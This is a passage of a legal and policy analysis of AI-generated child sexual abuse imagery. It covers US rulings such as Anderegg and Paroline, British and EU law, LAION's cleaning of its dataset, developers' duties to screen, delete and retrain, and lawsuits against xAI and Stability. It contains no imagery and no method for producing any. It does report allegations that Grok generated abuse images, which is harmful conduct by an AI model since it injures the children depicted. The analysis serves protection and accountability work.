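- Offenders may use virtual images to seduce children. The Court answered that the state can punish the offender without taking lawful material from other adults.
- The images may encourage viewers to commit abuse. The Court found only a remote connection.
- Virtual images sustain the market for real ones. The Court thought the opposite more likely, because few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a computer image would do.
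- Prosecutors may be unable to prove that a real photograph is real. The Court answered that the government may not ban lawful speech as a way to ban unlawful speech.

The Court's response to the market argument is a version of the substitution hypothesis, and it rested on a guess about how offenders would behave. Sheepshanks's evidence from online communities suggests the opposite, but it concerns people who already used real images, while the Court was writing about people who make them for money.

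Justice Thomas agreed with the result but thought the difficulty of proving that images show real children might one day justify a narrower law. At the time, the government could not name a defendant who had been acquitted by claiming his images were computer-generated. Justice O'Connor would have kept the ban on images of wholly computer-generated children and struck down only the part that covered young-looking adults. Chief Justice Rehnquist would have upheld the whole statute.

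Congress responded in 2003 by relying on obscenity law. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code punishes people who produce, distribute, receive or possess obscene pictures of minors in sexually explicit conduct, and it expressly does not require that the minor exist. The prosecutor does not have to identify a victim but must persuade a jury that the picture is obscene.

| Picture | Making or distributing it | Keeping it at home |
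|---|---|---|
| Photograph of real abuse | Crime, whether or not obscene | Crime |
| Real child's likeness in a sexual scene | Crime under the morphing provision | Crime under the same provision |
| Wholly synthetic and obscene | Crime under Section 1466A | Protected, according to one appeals court in 2026 |
| Wholly synthetic and not obscene | Protected | Protected |

Realistic sexual pictures of young children would usually be obscene, so the last row probably covers few of the images that worry child-protection bodies. Kennedy assumed that a depiction of a young child might be obscene even if the same depiction of an adult would not be. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn writes that prosecutors and courts have to respect these distinctions but online platforms probably won't. A platform that must report CSAM has no practical way to judge obscenity and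 identify the person shown, so it reports everything.

Juries have convicted under the obscenity law. In a trial that began in Springfield, Missouri, on 1 June 2026, a jury took about 50 minutes to find a man guilty (Justice Department, 2026). He had used an AI website to make obscene pictures of female celebrities as minors, and he had also received photographs of real children. The celebrities were adults, so the law on images of real children fitted the case badly, and the obscenity law gave the government another way to prosecute.

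### Paroline and harm with thousands of causes

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court asked how much one person owes for harm that thousands of people cause together. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing between 150 and 300 abuse images, two of which showed a woman the courts call Amy. Her uncle had abused her when she was eight and nine. Therapy had helped her recover, but at 17 she learned that people were trading the pictures, and her condition worsened. She sought restitution from Paroline for all her losses, nearly $3.4 million. Most of that was for lost income, and about $500,000 was for future treatment.

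Amy had never met Paroline, and her losses would have been much the same if he had never looked at her pictures. Under the ordinary test of causation he would owe nothing, and neither would anyone else who merely possessed the images. The justices split three ways:

- Five of them held that a court should order an amount that reflects the defendant's relative role in causing her losses.
- Chief Justice Roberts and two others thought the statute gave judges no way to calculate such a share, so Amy should get nothing under it.
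- Justice Sotomayor thought each offender should be liable for the whole amount, as the appeals court had ruled.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, suggested that a judge deciding what a defendant owes could start by considering how many people courts had already convicted over the same victim's images, how many more they were likely to convict, how many offenders were never caught, how many of her images the defendant had, and whether he had distributed them. If 1,000 equally responsible people shared a loss of $3.4 million, each would owe $3,400, and if there were 10,000, each would owe $340. Kennedy did not want awards to be merely token, but under his method each award shrinks as the pictures spread more widely and the victim suffers more.

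Congress dealt with part of that problem in the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018. In distribution and possession cases, the judge works out the victim's total losses, then orders the defendant to pay a share that reflects his role, but no less than $3,000. At that minimum, Amy would need payments from more than 1,100 convicted offenders to recover $3.4 million. A victim can instead choose a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, from a government reserve. Courts fund the reserve partly by ordering convicted offenders to pay up to $17,000 for possession, $35,000 for distribution and $50,000 for production, depending on their means.

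The majority's approach in *Paroline* is close to Parfit's earlier view that people can act wrongly as members of a group that together does harm. Supporters of the training-data argument can cite the case to show that the law doesn't excuse a contribution just because it was tiny or the harm would have happened anyway.

But Paroline possessed pictures of Amy. Someone who makes a wholly synthetic image has no picture of her, so a judge would have no identified victim's losses to divide. Section 1466A is also in the criminal code's obscenity chapter, while the restitution statute covers offences in the chapter on the sexual exploitation of children. The comparison with Paroline suits developers better than users. A developer who knowingly kept Amy's photographs in a training collection would be in much the same position as Paroline, even if the resulting model never produced an abuse image.

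### United States v. Anderegg

Steven Anderegg is the Wisconsin man whose case The Critic described. In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram account to NCMEC for sending a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. Police linked the account to Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home. The government alleges that he had used an image generator on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic images of children. Prosecutors charged him with four crimes:

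1. producing obscene images of minors
2. distributing them
3. transferring obscene material to a minor under 16
4. possessing at least one of the images

Anderegg asked the trial judge, James Peterson, to dismiss the charges. Peterson dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed before any trial. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, heard the case in October 2025 and decided it on 25 August 2026. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026), a summary from an American anti-exploitation charity, notes that the three judges ruled unanimously.

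According to a footnote in the opinion, the government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the images did not depict an actual child and could not "be linked to an actual child". Read literally, the second part of that concession also rules out a link to any child in the training data.

The full text in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning, which runs as follows:

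1. *Stanley* protects a person who keeps obscene material at home.
2. *Osborne* allows an exception for abuse images because of the harm to the real children they show.
3. Anderegg's images show no real child, so *Osborne* does not directly apply.
4. The government's remaining reasons for punishing possession are ones that the Supreme Court rejected in 2002.

Therefore the government cannot punish Anderegg for possessing the images at home.

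The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's laptop and software had crossed state lines, which brought his case under Congress's power over commerce. The judges replied that the film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. They also rejected limiting *Stanley* to pictures of adults, because that decision was based on the privacy of the home, not on what the films showed.

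The government's other reasons were grooming, normalisation, the market for real images and the difficulty of telling real from synthetic. In 2002 the Supreme Court had left room for a future case with "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, compared the government's new brief with its brief from the earlier case and found that it restated the same arguments. The judges also looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

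The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about the result but said that only the Supreme Court could overrule its own decisions. Their ruling covers only one of the four charges against Anderegg. The government can currently try him for making the images on his laptop and for sending them to a child, but not for having them at home.

The judgment gave the government until 23 November 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, unless a justice extended the deadline or the government sought a rehearing. By early December there were no reports of a rehearing petition or a Supreme Court filing. Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, want the Supreme Court to revisit the issue. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) argues that the justices who ruled in 2002 could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at this scale.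 In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*, Calvert (2026) thinks the case shows that the Court needs to clarify the law on both obscenity and virtual images.

### Why the judges left the training data undecided

The majority opinion does not discuss the generator's training data. Judge Lee raised it in a concurrence, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined and Judge Doris Pryor did not. He cited a law review article reporting that a major training dataset held hundreds of abuse images. Unlike the virtual images of 2002, he wrote, AI-generated ones might affect the demand for real abuse images "on which the AI models can train". If they did, many of the concerns in *Osborne* would return.

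Lee went no further because the government had not raised the point in its appeal, the record was too thin to evaluate it, and *Free Speech Coalition* bound the court anyway. So no court has accepted or rejected the training-data argument in this case, and the concurrence sets no precedent.

Lee's suggestion also differs from the training-data argument. He was concerned that people who want generators might create a demand for more photographs of abuse, which would harm other children in future. The training-data argument is that a generated image shares in a wrong done to the children in the dataset. LAION-5B is weak evidence for Lee's concern, because its compilers did not want the abuse images and gave nobody a reason to make more. The concern applies much better to people who deliberately train models on abuse images, because they do want such pictures, though they might only reuse old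 ones.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Federal law defines child pornography to include a picture whose production "involves the use of a minor" in sexually explicit conduct. A prosecutor who charged someone with possessing a wholly synthetic image could argue that it meets this definition, and so has victims, because training a model on an abuse photograph uses the minor in it. That argument stretches the wording, because Congress was describing what happens in front of a camera. Courts also usually read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

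If a judge accepted the reading, the prosecutor would still have to prove each step beyond reasonable doubt.

| What to prove | Possible evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on abuse images | Training records and hash matches | Developers may hold the only records, and modified copies differ from the original |
| This picture depended on those images | Data attribution or retraining | Methods are unreliable for large models, and nobody can lawfully run the direct test |
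| The use harmed a real child | Testimony from a survivor | For most pictures, nobody can say which survivor |
| The defendant knew | Messages, or the model's description | Most users of a general model know nothing about its data |

In an ordinary case, the defendant's knowledge might be the hardest thing to prove. Rehnquist's dissent in *Free Speech Coalition* cites an earlier decision in which the Court held that the government must prove a possessor knew his pictures showed real minors. By the same logic, a prosecutor relying on training data would probably have to show that the user knew real abuse images had been used to train the model.

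Attribution research cannot yet show a court that a generated image depended on real abuse images. Before an expert testifies in a federal court, the judge must find the expert's method reliable, and judges commonly consider its error rate. Nobody can legally measure that rate for abuse imagery. A defence lawyer could also argue that the model would probably have produced much the same picture without the abuse images.

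Better methods for tracing outputs to training images might not help prosecutors much. The easiest outputs to trace are near copies of a photograph, and *Osborne* or the morphing provision would probably cover those without any legal theory about training data.

Attribution also can't help assess Lee's point about the market, which concerns people's behavior rather than what a model learned. A prosecutor would need evidence that people trade, buy or produce abuse photographs to train models. Police could look for it in messages and payment records. Reports from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation establish that some offenders train on real abuse images, but not that this leads anyone to abuse more children.

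A person who deliberately trained a model on abuse photographs must have possessed them, which is already a crime. The prosecutor can charge that directly, without proving anything about the model's outputs. The training-data argument would therefore make a legal difference only for people who knowingly use somebody else's abuse-trained model, keep the resulting pictures at home and possess no real ones. The moral case that the wrong carries over from the training photographs to the generated pictures is also comparatively strong for this group, but so far no American court has ruled on the question.

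### Britain: pictures that look like photographs

British prosecutors can avoid these problems because the law on indecent photographs doesn't require a real child to be involved. Since 1994, the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered pseudo-photographs, meaning images that appear to be photographs, whether made by computer or otherwise. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the picture as one of a child. In England and Wales, making or distributing such an image carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing one carries up to five. The separate offence for drawings and other non-photographic pictures carries up to three years for possession.

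A British jury therefore has to decide what the picture looks like, and showing that a computer made it does not help the defendant. This avoids the difficulty of proof that worried Justice Thomas. But a conviction does not establish whether there was a victim, because the law would treat a picture from a model trained only on landscapes the same as one from a model trained on abuse photographs if they looked the same.

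In February 2025 the British government proposed an offence covering the tools themselves as part of its Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Commons passed that June. As introduced, the bill made it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a program or data file made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years.

The older law might already have covered some models, because it includes stored data that can be converted into a photograph. A model that had memorised an abuse photograph would arguably fit that description, but one that had only learned general patterns would be a much harder case. The tool offence avoids this question because it depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool for. It would probably not cover a general image generator with a few abuse images among billions of training pictures, but it would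 cover a model adapted to produce abuse imagery, even if it was trained on no abuse images.

In November 2025 the government also announced an amendment to let authorised bodies, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, test whether models can produce abuse imagery. These tests could show what a finished model can do, but not whether it learned to do it from abuse images.

### The European Union: an exemption that depends on the source material

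The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise "realistic images" of a child in sexually explicit conduct, whether or not the child exists. But Article 5(8) lets each state decide whether to punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it only for private use. The exemption applies only if there is no risk that the image will spread and nobody used sexual material showing a real child, or a person who appears to be a child, to produce it.

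This condition is the closest legislation comes to the training-data argument. Its drafters probably did not have machine learning in mind, because it dates from more than a decade before the LAION-5B audit, when the obvious way to use real material was to edit it. In a state that adopted the exemption, a court would have to decide whether a developer who trained a model on an abuse photograph used the photograph "for the purpose of" producing a picture that a stranger requested years later. The ordinary meaning of "purpose" favours the defendant if the photograph got into the data by accident, and the prosecutor if somebody chose it to make the model better at this kind of picture.

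Like the training-data argument, the exemption could lead to different treatment of two almost identical pictures because the models that made them were trained on different material. A state that wants to punish the makers of both has to decline the exemption, which the directive allows it to do.

The European Commission proposed a revised directive in February 2024, partly to make clear that the definition of child sexual abuse material covers AI-generated material. It would extend "realistic images" to realistic reproductions and representations. The European Parliament's negotiating position, adopted in June 2025, went further by calling for states to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse crimes. Like the British offence, that proposal depends on what someone built or adapted the system to do, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that it had learned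 from a real child's abuse.

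## What developers owe after abuse images are found

Criminal laws on synthetic imagery apply to people who make or keep the images, or who build tools for that purpose. They give little guidance to a developer who learns that a few of the billions of images it trained on show abuse. The developer's response is generally called remediation.

People give four reasons for thinking developers have duties once abuse images are found. The developer may still hold the images, the images may have shaped the model, the model may be able to produce new ones, or the developer may have wronged the children shown.

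| Duty | Main ground | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen data before training | Possession, wrong to the child | Pledge; US bill for a voluntary framework |
| Report what turns up | Possession | US law for online services |
| Delete the data | Possession | Law in the US and EU |
| Tell others who hold copies | Possession by others | Voluntary |
| Retrain without the images | Influence, wrong to the child | Proposal |
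| Withdraw the model | Influence or ability | Proposal; EU law where safeguards are missing |
| Notify survivors | Wrong to the child | Voluntary |
| Compensate survivors | Wrong to the child | US law allows lawsuits, but the claim over training is untested |

### Screening before training

Screening is the only step that prevents the wrong rather than repairing it, because a developer that checks web addresses and hashes against child-protection lists before downloading never holds the known images.

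Under section 2258A, the US federal reporting statute, online services must report the apparent CSAM they find but need not search for it. One reason is that if Congress ordered companies to search their users' files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government and exclude, on constitutional grounds, evidence they found without a warrant. That concern hardly applies to pictures a developer has copied from public websites.

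Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that large platforms in Britain will have to look for abuse images in publicly shared content from February 2027 if Parliament approves. The rules do not cover training data.

American law also gives developers a reason not to look for abuse images, because a company that finds none has nothing to report, and possession is a crime only if the company knows about the images. The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) is meant to weaken that incentive. The bill would give the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to publish a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting abuse images in training data collected by automated tools. It covers developers and companies that collect data, but not those who only use or deploy AI systems.

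In return, nobody could sue a developer for finding, removing or reporting images in line with the framework, unless the developer acted with malice, recklessness or gross negligence. This protection covers only how the developer handles the images it finds, so a survivor could probably still sue over earlier training. It also seems to bar lawsuits but not prosecutions.

Two senators introduced the bill on 22 July 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee the same day. In June 2026 the legislation tracker LegiList's page for it, *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), still listed that referral as the latest action. Amazon's reports are better evidence for such a bill than the press's misreading of them as a flood of AI-generated images, because the reports came from a company that was screening its data.

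How much abuse material screening finds also depends on the hash list. When LAION cleaned LAION-5B, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's list produced 1,129 matches, while the Internet Watch Foundation's produced 18. Screening against the foundation's list alone would have missed more than 99 per cent of the 2,236 links that LAION removed.

### The Safety by Design pledges

In 2024 ten companies promised to follow the Safety by Design principles, which Thorn had drawn up with the non-profit All Tech Is Human. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined later. Thorn says the programme aims to make models less able to produce abuse imagery, to detect more of what people still produce, and to limit the spread of the tools used to make it.

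Thorn planned to hold the companies to account with public progress reports, technical standards that outside auditors could use, and advice to lawmakers. It acknowledged that nobody faces legal liability for ignoring such guidelines. It also expected that some companies would not sign, and that others would sign but do nothing or move too slowly.

Since then, public information has come mostly from the companies themselves, five of which told Bloomberg that they scan their training data. Companies have disclosed even less about testing their models for abuse imagery. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found that few discuss it, possibly because they fear prosecution. Anthropic told her that its own experts do such tests, but did not describe them.

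The pledges also don't cover the many hobbyists who train models further. Thorn points out that companies can get tools such as PhotoDNA more easily than individuals can. It suggests that large institutions release training collections they have screened and outsiders have audited, so that hobbyists could start from clean data.

### Reporting and deleting

A developer who finds abuse images cannot just delete them. The REPORT Act of 2024 requires a company that reports material to NCMEC to preserve the report's contents for a year, which gives police more time to investigate. The sensible order is to remove the images from the training collection, report them with their hashes and web addresses, keep a secure copy for investigators, and destroy it when the year ends. The reporting law was written for online services, so it may not cover a university group that only trains models.

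European data protection law gives developers a separate reason to delete abuse images. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) wrote in a December notice that Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires immediate deletion of such images. That article obliges organisations to erase personal data they have processed unlawfully.

American possession law is poorly suited to training datasets. It offers a defence to a person who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them, which would not help a developer with hundreds. Thiel told Hendrix that the laws mostly concern intentional conduct and that nobody was sure how they applied to a thousand images among nearly six billion. CHILD USA's *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks for Addressing AI-Generated CSAM*, a survey of the law as of October 2024, lists the use of real abuse images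 in training data as an area where legislation is unclear. But developers who kept an unscreened copy of LAION-5B after the audit would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

The model itself is probably not illegal to possess. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, argues that a model's weights are unlikely to count as a "visual depiction" under the federal statute, and wants Congress to change that. The statute covers stored data that a computer can convert into an image, so a model that had memorised an abuse photograph might be an exception. For most models, a developer can comply with possession law by deleting the files, even if it keeps the weights.

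### How LAION cleaned its dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, took down the derived datasets it knew of, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION complains that it learned of the Stanford report from Bloomberg journalists a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn a software company privately so that it can fix a flaw before criminals learn about it.

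LAION has a point, since a warning would have let it withdraw the dataset sooner. But Thiel told Hendrix that the person who first tipped off Stanford had already tried and failed to get anyone to act. A private warning would also not have removed the copies other people had downloaded.

Thiel concluded that the dataset needed a drastic revision, such as removing all explicit material or all pictures of children. He had first thought it would be enough to delete the bad links and publish the shorter list. But the sites that host such datasets keep a public record of every change, so an update that removed a few thousand links would publicly list the addresses of abuse images, some of them still online.

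LAION responded by releasing Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. In early 2023, LAION had computed hashes of the dataset's images so that users could tell if someone had replaced the image at a listed address. It compared these with hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Thiel, and found the 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them.

To hide those links, LAION removed a far larger number of others at the same time. It published two versions:

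- *Re-LAION-5B-research* also leaves out entries that LAION's software had rated as very probably pornographic and whose captions triggered a keyword filter. This removed about 65 million entries, or 1.1 per cent of the dataset.
- *Re-LAION-5B-research-safe* uses a much lower cut-off and leaves out most sexual content. This removed about 176 million entries, or 3 per cent.

Even in the smaller of these deletions, only about one removed entry in 29,000 was a suspect link.

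People who still have an old copy of the list can clean it by deleting every entry missing from the new version. If the old list has entries A to F and the new one has only A, C and F, they delete B, D and E, along with any pictures downloaded from those addresses. Perhaps only D was suspect, but they can remove it without learning which entry it was or looking at the pictures.

The method hides the suspect links among other deleted links, which reduces the risk of exposing them but doesn't eliminate it. It identifies only images that those organisations knew about by July 2024, although the broader deletions probably removed some unknown ones too. Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

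LAION used the same release to remove links to ordinary photographs of children. Human Rights Watch had sent it 399 links that might expose children's private information. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every match. It also asks people who download the new dataset to state their affiliation. It strongly advises against using the dataset for commercial products, but the licence it chose permits commercial use.

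No law made LAION trace everyone who had downloaded the old version, and copies kept turning up. Thorn found one that a user had uploaded to Hugging Face, which disabled access after Thorn reported it. Gupta proposed that every organisation working on generative AI search its own servers for affected datasets and any models trained on them.

### Withdrawing models trained on the old data

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix in December 2023 that most of the harm lay in the models, and that he knew of no platform that had removed one. When the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, came out, he called on developers to withdraw the "tainted models" too.

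Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version of the model, had disappeared from Hugging Face the day before. Runway, which had released it, called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code". Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still publicly available. Hugging Face told Harris that it had not removed the model. None of the companies publicly gave the audit as the reason for the removal.

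The removal had a limited effect. Thorn found no sign that other hosting sites, including one whose owner had signed the Safety by Design pledges, had done the same. Thiel estimated that probably thousands of models had been derived from version 1.5, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot withdraw the model completely, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

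Thorn wants platforms to remove models trained on abuse images until someone has rebuilt them without those images. It also wants platforms to remove any model that can produce abuse imagery until it has better safeguards, even if the model never trained on abuse images.

European law has taken up the ability-based approach. Since 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited companies from putting an AI system on the market if it is intended to produce CSAM, or if it would foreseeably and repeatedly do so and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from INHOPE, the international association of abuse-reporting hotlines, adds that the second ban covers only systems that produce the material without significant technical modification.

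The regulation mentions data cleaning as one possible safeguard, alongside output filters and training a model to refuse requests. A company could therefore comply without cleaning its training data if its other safeguards worked well enough, and cleaning the data would not guarantee compliance. Further training by a user probably counts as significant modification, so the rule may not cover it, though Creţu and colleagues found that filtering gave no protection in that case. For open models, the regulation requires companies to fix problems as far as is reasonable given how they released the model. It is not yet clear what that requires for copies nobody can recall.

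### Testing models and auditing data

A developer cannot know whether its safeguards work without trying to defeat them, a practice called red teaming. In the United States, a test that succeeds in producing abuse imagery might be a crime. Mithani reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers who run such tests. Arkansas has an exception in its state law, but it does not protect against federal prosecution. David Rust-Smith of Thorn told her that even Thorn does less testing than it would like because nobody knows which parts are legally risky.

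Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow law that protects good-faith testers. She would limit protection to a company's employees and contractors, because offenders might pose as testers. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did for computer security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. After the scandal over sexualised images from Grok, she again urged Congress to act, according to a summary by Newser. She told Mithani that some people in Congress see legal protection as a favour to large technology companies.

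Britain is closer to protecting testers. Under the government's plan for authorised testing, ministers would make regulations that name the testers and give them a defence to the relevant offences, according to a memorandum to the UK Parliament. The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026, but the new offence on image generators was still marked as not in force in the version of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) online in August. The EU regulation allows authorised testing where national law provides a defence.

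Auditing the training data is harder still, because possession law prevents most outsiders from inspecting the pictures. Gupta suggests a zero-knowledge proof of training, a cryptographic technique that would let a developer show an auditor that a particular dataset had produced the model and that no image in it matched a list of known abuse images, without revealing the dataset. If this worked at scale, a closed developer could no longer say that outsiders have to take its word about its training data. But the technique is new, would require a lot of computation for large models, and could rule out only images that were already on a list.

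### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has several times made companies destroy models built with data they should not have used. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software and had kept pictures it had promised to delete. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete the data and the models and algorithms it had developed wholly or partly from that data.

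In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over an app that had collected information from children under 13 without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the algorithms it had built with that information.

These orders depend on how a company got its data. The commission did not have to show how much any picture contributed to a model, or that the company could not have lawfully built one as good. If a regulator applied the phrase "in whole or in part" literally to an image generator, 1,008 pictures among 5.85 billion would be enough for an order to cover the model.

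The comparison is still imperfect because neither case concerned abuse images. Both companies settled, so no court tested the orders. The companies had also wronged their own customers, whose data was central to the product, whereas a developer that scraped abuse images by accident has deceived nobody and has no business relationship with the survivors.

If a developer publicly promises to screen its training data and then does not, the Federal Trade Commission could argue that the company deceived the public, much as it did in the Everalbum case. The Safety by Design principles may therefore have some legal force even though they are voluntary.

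### Whether a developer must retrain

The case for retraining starts from the fact that a model trained on abuse images has different weights from one trained without them. Thorn argues that everything the model produces, including harmless pictures, reflects that difference. Jane Doe 1's lawyers, quoted by Gizmodo, make a related argument against xAI, saying that removing individual pictures would leave their influence in the model.

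The case for deleting a model trained on abuse images does not have to rest on how much the images influenced it. Experiments suggest that a handful of pictures among billions has only a slight influence. But if a developer had no right to use a survivor's picture, it can seem wrong to let it keep what it made with the picture, just as Everalbum could not keep its algorithms. Also, if developers could always keep models trained on only a few abuse images, careless ones would lose nothing by not screening.

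It seems unfair to make survivors prove that abuse images had a large influence on a model, since nobody can lawfully measure that influence and only the developer has the training records. A developer that wants to keep its model could at least be required to show that it checked for repeated copies of abuse images, because a model is most likely to memorise those.

Opponents of compulsory retraining can reply that the new model would probably behave like the old one, so children would be no safer. The survivor would know that her picture no longer had any part in the model, which may matter to her, but nobody could detect the difference.

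The cost of retraining also matters. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, said training the first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, which is roughly $600 for each of the 1,008 confirmed entries. A company could afford that, but newer models cost far more to train, and the money might help survivors more if it paid for therapy or for taking their images down.

The duty to retrain would also have no clear end. A developer that retrained in January 2024 without Thiel's 1,008 confirmed entries would have had to do it again that August, when LAION published its total of 2,236. Child-protection bodies keep adding to their lists, and each addition could reveal another image that the model had trained on. Requiring retraining after every discovery would be hard to defend when the discovery is one picture among billions.

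These objections are persuasive against requiring a developer to retrain immediately because of a few images it had no reason to expect. They are much weaker for a developer that trained on unscreened web data after December 2023, because it knew the risk and could have avoided most of it cheaply. They also do not excuse any developer from screening the next model's training data. Companies replace image generators often, so a developer can usually retire the affected model and train its successor on clean data at little extra cost.

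None of the objections hold for a model that someone has further trained on a collection of abuse images. The only reasonable response is to destroy the further-trained version.

### Notifying and compensating survivors

A developer usually does not know who the children in its training data are. Child-protection bodies can sometimes match an image to an identified survivor, but only if the developer's report includes the image or its hash. Amazon's reports included neither, so nobody could have used them to notify survivors.

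Even a well-informed notice might do harm. Jane Doe 1 already receives many letters about new prosecutions. A letter saying that a company had trained on her picture, together with billions of others, might distress her without giving her any way to act on it. But a survivor who never hears of the training cannot ask for deletion or compensation. The simplest solution is to let survivors decide in advance whether they want such notices.

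Survivors in the United States have two main ways to seek compensation. Criminal courts can order restitution, but only from people they have convicted. Under a federal statute known as Masha's Law, victims of certain child exploitation crimes can sue in civil court for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. Jane Doe 1's suit against xAI relies on that statute, according to CyberScoop, and her lawyers say the class has thousands of members. If a court awarded each member the fixed sum, xAI would owe $150 million for every thousand members.

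Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports that the destruction order the survivor seeks would cover abuse material that Grok allegedly generated. Her lawyers allege that xAI used Grok's own output to train it further, so abuse images it generated could have influenced later versions.

A separate suit may test what a developer owes for releasing a model. In July 2026, plaintiffs already suing xAI added Stability AI as a defendant. According to CyberScoop, they allege that Stability released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that its training data contained abuse images, and has since refused to change its safeguards. The timing may be a problem for them because Stability released the model in 2022, more than a year before the Stanford audit. They will need evidence that it knew earlier, or will have to rely on what it did afterwards.

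Lieff Cabraser, one of the law firms in the case, says someone used the newest plaintiffs' family photographs to make abuse images with Grok. A ruling in their favour would therefore not establish that survivors can recover damages solely because a model was trained on images of their abuse.

Congress may widen survivors' rights to sue. MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026) reports that two senators moved in June 2026 to attach the STOP CSAM Act to the annual defence bill. The act would let victims sue companies that host abuse material. It is doubtful whether keeping a private training collection would count as hosting.

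The main obstacle to suing over training is proving knowledge, because Masha's Law covers victims of specified crimes, and possessing abuse images is a crime only if done knowingly. Gupta proposes strict liability for anyone who releases an unvetted web-scale dataset. Under that rule, a survivor would not have to prove what the compilers knew. It would apply more directly to organisations like LAION, a non-profit that gave its dataset away, than to the companies that earned money from models trained on it.
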